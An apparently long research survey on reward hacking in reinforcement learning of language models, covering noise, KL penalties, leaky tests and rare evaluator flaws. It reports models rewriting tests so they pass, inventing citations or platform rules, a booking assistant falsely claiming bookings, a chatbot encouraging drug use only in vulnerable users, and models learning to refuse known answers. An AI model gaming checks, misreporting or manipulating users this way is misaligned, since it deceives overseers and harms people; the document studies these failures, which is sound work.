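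In the same study as their random reversals, Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.2%, almost as high as with random reversals on 40% of questions. Accuracy then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer. A penalty for repetition did not stop this because the model varied its wording. The phrases accompanied good reasoning at first, but rewarding them consistently led the model to overuse them.

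### How long noise can hide a bias

Noise delays the discovery of a bias. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.1 to the score of any response that ends with a summary, and its scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score of n such responses has a standard error of 0.5/√n. With 100 responses this is 0.05, so the bonus raises their average two standard errors above a well-measured baseline. If only 1% of responses end with a summary, collecting those 100 takes about 10,000 samples.

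In general, for a bonus d, a noise level s and a feature that appears in a fraction f of responses, the number of samples is

N = 4s²/(f d²).

| Bonus | Share of responses with the feature | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 250,000 |

A run as small as those of Lyu and colleagues, with 76,800 scored responses, would probably find the first two biases and miss the others. Noise therefore does protect against biases that are weak or rare, especially those that are both.

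Each training update adds a small push from the bonus and a larger random one, without first testing whether the bonus is statistically significant. The total push from the bonus grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the random pushes partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of that number. After N samples, the bonus has contributed about twice as much as the typical random drift. If the feature has become more common by then, it collects further rewards faster, but random drift could make a rare feature disappear first.

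A developer who added noise to the ratings to hide biases would also hide real improvements of the same size. An improvement that raises the average rating by 0.1, such as a slightly clearer explanation, takes just as many samples to detect as a bias that raises it by 0.1.

In RLHF, much of the noise from human raters averages out before policy training begins, because developers first fit a reward model to many ratings. Ratings in Chatbot Arena match the rule "prefer the longer response" 57.1% of the time. About 200 comparisons are enough to put that rate two standard errors above chance, and preference datasets often contain many thousands. The trained reward model gives a response the same score each time, so the policy learns from the raters' average preference for length without their inconsistency. If there are too few ratings, the reward model may instead memorise some of the raters'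 random mistakes, which then become fixed errors that a policy can exploit.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

A judge may accept an exploit on one attempt and reject it on the next. Whether training still reinforces the exploit depends on what else the policy can do. In a GRPO group of eight, suppose one response uses the exploit and the other seven are honest attempts:

- If all seven honest attempts fail, a rejected exploit costs nothing and an accepted one gets an advantage of +2.47. Training therefore favours the exploit even if it seldom works.
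- If one honest attempt succeeds, the exploit has an advantage of +1.62 when it works and −0.35 when it fails. It must work about 18% of the time to gain on average.
- If four honest attempts succeed, it must work about 56% of the time.

Inconsistent grading thus offers the least protection on problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

The policy may also learn when an exploit works. Suppose half of a company's raters check citations and half never do. If the company assigns raters at random, an invented citation succeeds about half the time, and the policy cannot improve those odds. But if doctors who check citations rate the medical answers, and people who don't check them rate the legal ones, the policy can predict the kind of rater from the prompt's subject. If the two subjects are equally common, invented citations spread evenly across them would still succeed about half the time, but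 the policy can learn to invent citations only in legal answers, where they always succeed.

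## Does a penalty for straying from the starting model prevent it?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from the starting model. Unlike noise, it doesn't change the scores the policy receives. It is the most direct way to enforce the limited change that Davis relied on.

### What the penalty does to the best policy

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained policy, then for a given prompt

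D = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that uses a phrase in 60% of its responses instead of 1%, and is otherwise the same, has a divergence of 2.1 nats.

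With the penalty, training maximises E[R(y)] − βD, where β sets the penalty's strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), named here as *On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

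R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, so

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. An undeserved reward then counts as evidence just as a deserved one does.

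The constant Z cancels when we compare two responses, so the best policy multiplies the starting ratio of their probabilities by exp((R₁ − R₂)/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses this result to explain reward hacking. If a flaw adds a bonus d to every response with some pattern, and the rest of the score is unrelated to the pattern, the odds of the pattern rise by a factor of exp(d/β).

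For d = 1, the factor is about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and 148 when β is 0.2. A pattern that starts at a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 148 gives about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

| Starting frequency | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.2 | Best policy, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | Over 99.99% |

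With β at 0.2, the penalty keeps a flaw that starts in one in a million responses very rare, but lets one that starts in 1% of responses spread to most of them. It therefore protects least against the flaws easiest to find. It also holds back rare good behaviour just as strongly, because the formula contains only the starting probability and the score. A correct method that the policy uses once in a million attempts would also reach only 0.015% of attempts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the penalty leaves a gap in correctness at the optimum even when the reward is correctness itself.

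### When a stronger penalty favours the exploit

The imagined judge of mathematics answers shows how this can backfire. If we treat every confident error as earning its average score of 0.6, the best policies are:

| Penalty strength β | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 49% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
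| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

Strengthening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 makes confident errors about five times as common. The starting model produces confident errors more often than the intended behaviour, and a strong penalty preserves much of that difference. A penalty for straying from the starting model can therefore preserve an exploit when the intended behaviour is rarer than the exploit in that model.

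This example depends on the judge giving right answers the highest scores. If an exploit scores higher than good work, a weaker penalty makes the exploit more common.

These calculations describe the best policy under the penalty, but training may never reach that policy. In practice, the penalty coefficient is often much smaller than 0.2. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes β = 1 as far above the values common in RLVR, such as 0.04. At 0.04, even the one-in-a-million pattern would dominate the best policy. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. For accept-or-reject scores, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the division at least roughly doubles the rewards relative to the penalty. Under these settings, a rare flaw stays rare mainly because the policy seldom or never samples it.

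### What happened as policies moved away

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues helped make the penalty standard in RLHF for language models with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and subtracted β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward model's score for each summary. They wanted the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had been trained on.

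One experiment tested how far policies could safely move from the starting model by training them with different values of the penalty coefficient β against an early version of the reward model. People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the starting model, people at first liked their summaries more. When the policies moved further, people liked the summaries less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

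The method worked well with moderate optimisation. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on examples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the large model's scores as the true reward.

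The true reward rose and then fell as KL distance grew. If d = √D, the gain in true reward closely followed

d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where D is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. By that point, according to the formula, the policy has lost everything it gained.

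Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. These results cover the errors reward models make when they imitate an evaluator, but not biases in the human ratings themselves, because the large model's preferences were correct by definition.

### Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

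Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several penalty strengths. At any given KL distance from the starting model, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalised ones but the same true rewards, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The penalty made policies settle closer to the starting model, but stopping an unpenalised run earlier would have had the same effect on the true reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other experiments.

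A similar curve appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit therefore does not necessarily favour quality over a simple feature, since learning the simple feature may use less of the budget.

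Later experiments were more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength in each setting and compared the result with unpenalised training. The table shows accuracy on new problems for grade-school mathematics, and how often the policy's response beat a reference response for general instructions.

| Task and evaluator | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
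|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics, program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics, LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics, LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

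When a program checked the answers, the penalty slowed the smaller policy's learning and hardly affected the larger one. With an LLM judge, the larger policy collapsed without the penalty, writing excessive brackets and new HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. The penalty prevented the collapse, though accuracy was 17 points below the same policy's accuracy with the program.

The results on general instructions conflict more directly with the early-stopping explanation, because the researchers stopped those runs early both with and without the penalty, and the penalty still helped. But GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences used to train the reward models and judged the final responses, so a policy that learned to satisfy that model's biases would have scored better on this test.

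### Do developers still use it?

Many current recipes have dropped the penalty or made it very weak, especially when a program checks the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing it common practice and says this did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the penalty requires a copy of the starting model, and the developers' two GPUs did not have enough memory for both models. *Euston* (2026), a project to make a model less sycophantic about mathematics, kept the penalty at a strength of only 0.001.

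Other developers adjust the penalty's strength to suit the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *SpatialThinker* (2025), by contrast, found that removing a penalty with a strength of 0.01 noticeably reduced the performance of a model that reasons about images, particularly on three-dimensional tasks.

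Some developers keep a KL penalty mainly for stability, and the reference may then be a recent version of the policy instead of the starting model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing such a penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse. Because the reference moves with the policy, this penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually get from the starting model.

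The published strength of the penalty, β, can also be misleading. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that a simple but incorrect way of estimating the penalty's gradient does not enforce the penalty at any value of β.

### Flaws with extreme scores

A KL penalty makes training trade off reward against distance from the starting model. This can fail if an evaluator occasionally gives enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also treats the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly values of X become rarer as they get more extreme.

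A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least as fast as one of these exponentials. Suppose a policy changes so that a share 10/t of its responses score above t. This adds roughly 10 or more to its average score. The table compares the resulting KL divergence from the starting model when the starting probability of a score above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is exp(−t) (light-tailed).

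| Scores above | Share of responses after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain while staying at almost zero KL distance from the starting model by producing more extreme responses less often. In the second row, 99.99% of its responses come from practically the same distribution as before, so the average true reward may barely change. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL distance. If the error causes the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can do this without being any better than the starting model.

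The penalty can work when the tails are light. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might still find strings that the reward model overrates more.

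Light tails alone do not make a reward model safe, because its error often depends on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, V, follows a standard bell curve. The error averages zero at every value of V, but it is nonzero only for middling responses, those with V between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for high scores yields an average V of about zero. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

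The heavy-tail result shows only that bad policies exist at a small KL distance from the starting model, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL distance and reward would both keep growing. The result also doesn't apply to a judge that only accepts or rejects, since its scores cannot exceed 1.

For scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a policy D nats from the starting model differs from it in average score by at most √(D/2), on both the true reward and the proxy. At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1, but at 2 nats it is 1, which rules out nothing. Picking the best of 1,000 responses already moves a policy about 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves it much further for a comparable improvement. A penalty strong enough to provide a useful guarantee would therefore prevent most of the learning too.

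### Other ways to limit a policy

One alternative is to charge more for making rare responses common. The chi-squared divergence does this by averaging the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = Σ_y π(y)[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

The two measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger:

| Change in a pattern's frequency | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
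| From 1% to 60% | 2.1 | 35 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when a policy learns from a fixed set of preferences. They replace it with a chi-squared penalty, a one-line change to a popular algorithm, and prove that the new version limits over-optimisation. The table suggests, though, that the chi-squared penalty helps most against rare flaws, which a KL penalty of a given strength already restrains more than common ones.

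*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee for the chi-squared penalty that does not depend on the proxy being accurate everywhere. It applies the penalty to the situations and actions a policy encounters, not only to its choices in each situation. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward-hacking policy made cars stop indefinitely on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, then

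gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)[gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the policy might have become worse. To use the formula, developers need an estimate of r, and therefore some independent information about the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the recommended penalty grows stronger as this correlation gets weaker.

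The chi-squared penalty has not always done better in practice. In SpatialThinker's comparison, it did worse than a KL penalty and, on several tasks, worse than no penalty. But both penalties had a strength of 0.01, and the same strength can limit the model much more tightly with chi-squared divergence, so the comparison doesn't settle which measure is better.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead bases the penalty on a distance that accounts for similarity in meaning. This method consistently outperformed a KL penalty, and its penalties tended to be smaller. This could leave a policy freer to reword its answers, but better overall performance doesn't show that the method blocks exploits.

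Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the size of the policy gradient. They reason that many exploits are narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy would sharply reduce the reward. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the evaluator to be more accurate. With the LLM judge of mathematics, the gradient penalty raised the larger policy's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. It also did better when the program checked the answers, reaching 75.7%, so it prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

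Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the KL penalty but regularly replacing its reference, initially the starting model, with the current policy. On Reddit summaries, this raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, though it gave no benefit for one of the four policies tested. In theory, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so the best policy after i resets is the same as under a single penalty of strength β/i. Weakening the penalty without resets did not match the results, so they attribute the gain to flatter regions found along the way.

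A gradient penalty could itself steer training towards an exploit if a judge overrates a wide range of responses, because the exploit may then sit in a flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no such method, including a penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers when the verifier is its only source of information about correctness. Two tasks could share a verifier that accepts responses A and B, with only A correct in the first task and only B correct in the second. Training would produce the same records for both, so any rule that makes B rarer in the first task would also make the correct answer rarer in the second.

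A penalty can still work well on particular tasks if the starting model happens to favour correct answers or if exploits are narrow. For a guarantee, developers need more information about which accepted responses are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a correction that uses audits of some accepted responses. In a language-model experiment, this correction reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

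## Does training miss rare or idiosyncratic flaws?

Training can miss a flaw because the policy never writes a response that triggers it, or because the flaw has no pattern to learn, as with a wrong entry in an answer key. Sampling more responses can uncover a rarely triggered flaw, but it doesn't turn one wrong entry into a trick that works on other questions.

### Errors with no pattern

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which of an evaluator's errors carry over to new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the evaluator was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the trained model on about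 750 others.

One evaluator accepted all the right answers and an arbitrary selection of wrong ones. It ran each question and wrong answer through a hash, a function that turns text into an effectively arbitrary number, and accepted the answer if the number fell in a fixed 35% of the range. The same wrong answer to the same question always got the same verdict, but the verdicts on one question didn't help predict the verdicts on another.

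The policies memorised these errors. After training, the evaluator accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

Yue and Vance compared several kinds of error by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Evaluator's error | Share of the effect that carried over |
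|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts most wrong answers of five or more words | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

The policy could exploit a judge's error on new questions when it could recognise what triggered the error, in the question or in the form of its own answer. Mistakes peculiar to one judge were mostly exploitable only on the training questions, because they concerned particular answers.

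### Twelve verdicts about lost countries

A judge can also have an unusual bias about a whole category, and the policies learned this kind of bias easily. At their default settings, the judges accepted so many answers that the policies hardly ever learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be right.

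The strict judges rejected correct capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, more often than those of present-day countries. During training, Llama gave 12 correct answers about former states, and its judge rejected 11 of them. The researchers then tested Llama on 187 former-state capitals that it could name before training and that hadn't appeared in training. It answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, but still answered almost every question about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten them.

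To check that the 12 verdicts were responsible, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of the answers it rejected at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then changed only those 12 verdicts. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Llama saw each training question about five times and wrote eight responses each time, so the increase came from scoring roughly 490 of its 30,720 responses differently.

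This flaw is a false negative, and the policy avoided it by abstaining, which earned half credit whether or not the judge would have accepted the capital. The policy also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judge did. A judge based on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the policy trained on its verdicts abstained on 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The half credit may explain part of this, because an answer that the judge accepts 16% of the time earns less on average than abstaining, and one that it accepts 54% of the time earns slightly more. But a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges.

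A majority vote of five judges did not remove the bias. At the same strictness, the panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and policies trained on its verdicts refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same right answers. Ordinary monitoring would have missed the problem because these policies abstained about as often, and refused about as many known answers overall, as policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

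All these runs used a KL penalty of strength 0.2, five times the 0.04 common in RLVR. The penalty did not stop the policies from abandoning a category, perhaps because the prompt already offered "I don't know" as a reply. But it may have helped keep errors about single answers from spreading. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed. In one of three such runs, a smaller model called Granite answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

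### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Incomplete programming tests are a natural example of errors that don't generalise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, trained small models on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark. Some runs rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem. Others rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The runs used no KL penalty.

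In the main comparison, a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned 8.4 percentage points more training reward with the original tests, but the two groups of policies finished only 0.2 points apart on separate problems. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests did not clearly change during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

The original tests did reward mistakes. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the larger test set, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from these runs and confirmed that about 48% contained real bugs. Many of the others were acceptable programs that the additional tests wrongly rejected.

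Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, because 400 might have been too few for exploitation to develop. The share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow for either model. The experiment could have detected modest growth for one model, but it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points for the other.

The likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 buggy programs were different. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistakes, and the tests failed to filter them out. In the programming runs by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, policies found that writing the expected answers into the program worked on many problems. The models Zhang trained had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have found such a method.

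### Why models don't bribe their raters

Some flaws go unused because exploiting them rarely increases reward. In an exchange with Wentworth about biased ratings, Davis asked why language models don't threaten or bribe raters, given that GPT-4 could clearly think of doing so. A reward model might learn that people sometimes give in to threats or bribes.

Wentworth, still writing as Doomimir, replied that threats and bribes are poor ways to get high ratings because raters know the model can't hurt them and probably won't pay them. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembered it, only two people succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended.

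Models rarely offer bribes and raters rarely accept them, so training has little chance to reinforce bribery. We can infer little from this about tricks that do work on raters, such as citing sources that nobody will check. Wentworth thought these tricks were the real concern and that "threats and bribes" were only a stand-in for them. LLM judges can also fall for tricks that would fool few people. For example, the policies trained by Liu and colleagues raised their scores by inventing platform rules.

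Davis suggested that bribery would move a policy far from its starting model in KL divergence. A later comment in the exchange pointed out that web text contains plenty of threats and promises, so a pretrained model assigns them more than a negligible probability. A KL penalty restrains a one-in-a-million pattern much more than one that pretraining has already made fairly common.

### A few bad examples in earlier training

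Even if a policy hardly ever exploits a flaw, a change to the policy before reinforcement learning begins can make the flaw discoverable. *Countdown-Code* describes a case where this happened by accident. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it could cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass.

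When the researchers trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had written when it couldn't find an answer.

The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But within about 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were learning to cheat, and both had cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Larger models were generally more susceptible, though Llama-3.1-8B was an exception.

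The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. A later experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on only 2,000 solutions, of which 100 to 400 were cheats. The model then cheated about 80% of the time, even with 100 bad examples, fewer than in the original dataset.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. In its most likely responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The filter let the bad examples through because it used the same flawed test as the later training. Gupta and Joshi note that filtering on the true reward removes this inherited cheating.

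### Longer runs and more samples

Training can also reach rare flaws by sampling more. If a policy writes a pattern with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

| Frequency of the pattern | 76,800 responses | 10 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 99.95% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 7.4% | 99.995% |
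| One in a billion | 0.008% | 1.0% |

A run with 76,800 responses, the size Lyu and colleagues used, would probably not sample a one-in-a-million exploit, but a run 130 times larger almost certainly would. Small experiments therefore understate the risk that rare flaws pose in large runs.

Sampling an exploit once is usually not enough to establish it, and the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs needed hundreds of rewards. But each reward makes the model more likely to produce the exploit again.

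Results from longer training support the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on logic puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels, so some models listed each example's label instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The shortcut became more common with longer training and with more reasoning effort.

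### More capable policies

A weak policy may be unable to carry out an exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that greater ability can make reward hacking worse. They trained agents in four simulations with nine flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

In a motorway simulation, the true goal was to shorten journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Small networks merged cars from the on-ramp into the traffic. Larger networks stopped a car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

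The true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of these cases it dropped suddenly at a certain network size. A developer who extrapolated from smaller networks wouldn't have predicted the drop. But greater ability didn't always lower the true reward. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting and measured the game score as the true reward. More capable agents generally did better on both, because surviving longer also earned points.

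These agents were small networks that learned each simulation from scratch. A larger language model also starts out better at the intended task, so fewer of its exploits will score above average. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies did not over-optimise the reward model at a noticeably shorter distance from the starting model. *Kevin* gives an example of both effects, in which a stronger model stopped copying the reference program but found a subtler exploit.

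More capable models may also make mistakes that are harder for an evaluator to catch. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrongly accepted ones. Given one of each, both written by the small trained policy, it would rate the correct program higher about 89% of the time. For programs it had written itself, it would do so only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second model did about as badly on the same programs, so the judge probably wasn't just being lenient towards its own work. But the two sets of programs differed in other ways, and the test covered only one benchmark.

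### Flaws that only a few evaluators have

A flaw may seem too rare to matter if only a few raters have it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users give a thumbs-up when it encourages a harmful habit, while most others dislike this. The encouragement earns 0.9 on average from the vulnerable users and 0.1 from everyone else, and sensible advice earns 0.5 from both groups. The average scores are:

- sensible advice for everyone: 0.5
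- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116
- encouragement only for the vulnerable users: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.508

A policy will learn to give sensible advice if it can't tell the users apart. If it can, it will do slightly better by encouraging only the vulnerable users. The average gain is tiny, but the gain is 0.4 on prompts from vulnerable users, which are the prompts where the policy has to behave differently.

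Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of targeting in simulations. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with especially high or low ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model had already been safety-trained and almost always behaved well. The method relied on random variation in the model's responses to find exploits and had no special way of searching for them.

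The researchers first made every simulated user easy to exploit. Within a few rounds, a therapy chatbot began to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users said they wanted to do these things. A booking assistant learned to hide errors, sometimes by claiming it had made a booking when it hadn't. Users couldn't see the failed attempt and tended to respond badly to news of an error.

They then made most of the therapy users resistant to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An audit of its typical conversations could easily miss this, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

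The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice. The text about each user implied either that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, or that they were independent. Real users may give weaker clues. But the result fits what Yue and Vance found with former states, where the 12 decisive questions made up 1.6% of the training set. In both cases, the prompt gave the policy enough information to learn a separate behaviour for a small group.

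Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data was somewhat more effective, but in some settings the models learned subtler manipulation that the judges didn't filter out.

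### Does reinforcement learning only reweight existing behaviour?

A flaw's rarity offers less protection if reinforcement learning can produce new behaviour. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that training with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. When given many attempts at each problem, their models solved more problems before this training than after it. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training had enabled a small model to solve some problems it had previously failed on every attempt.

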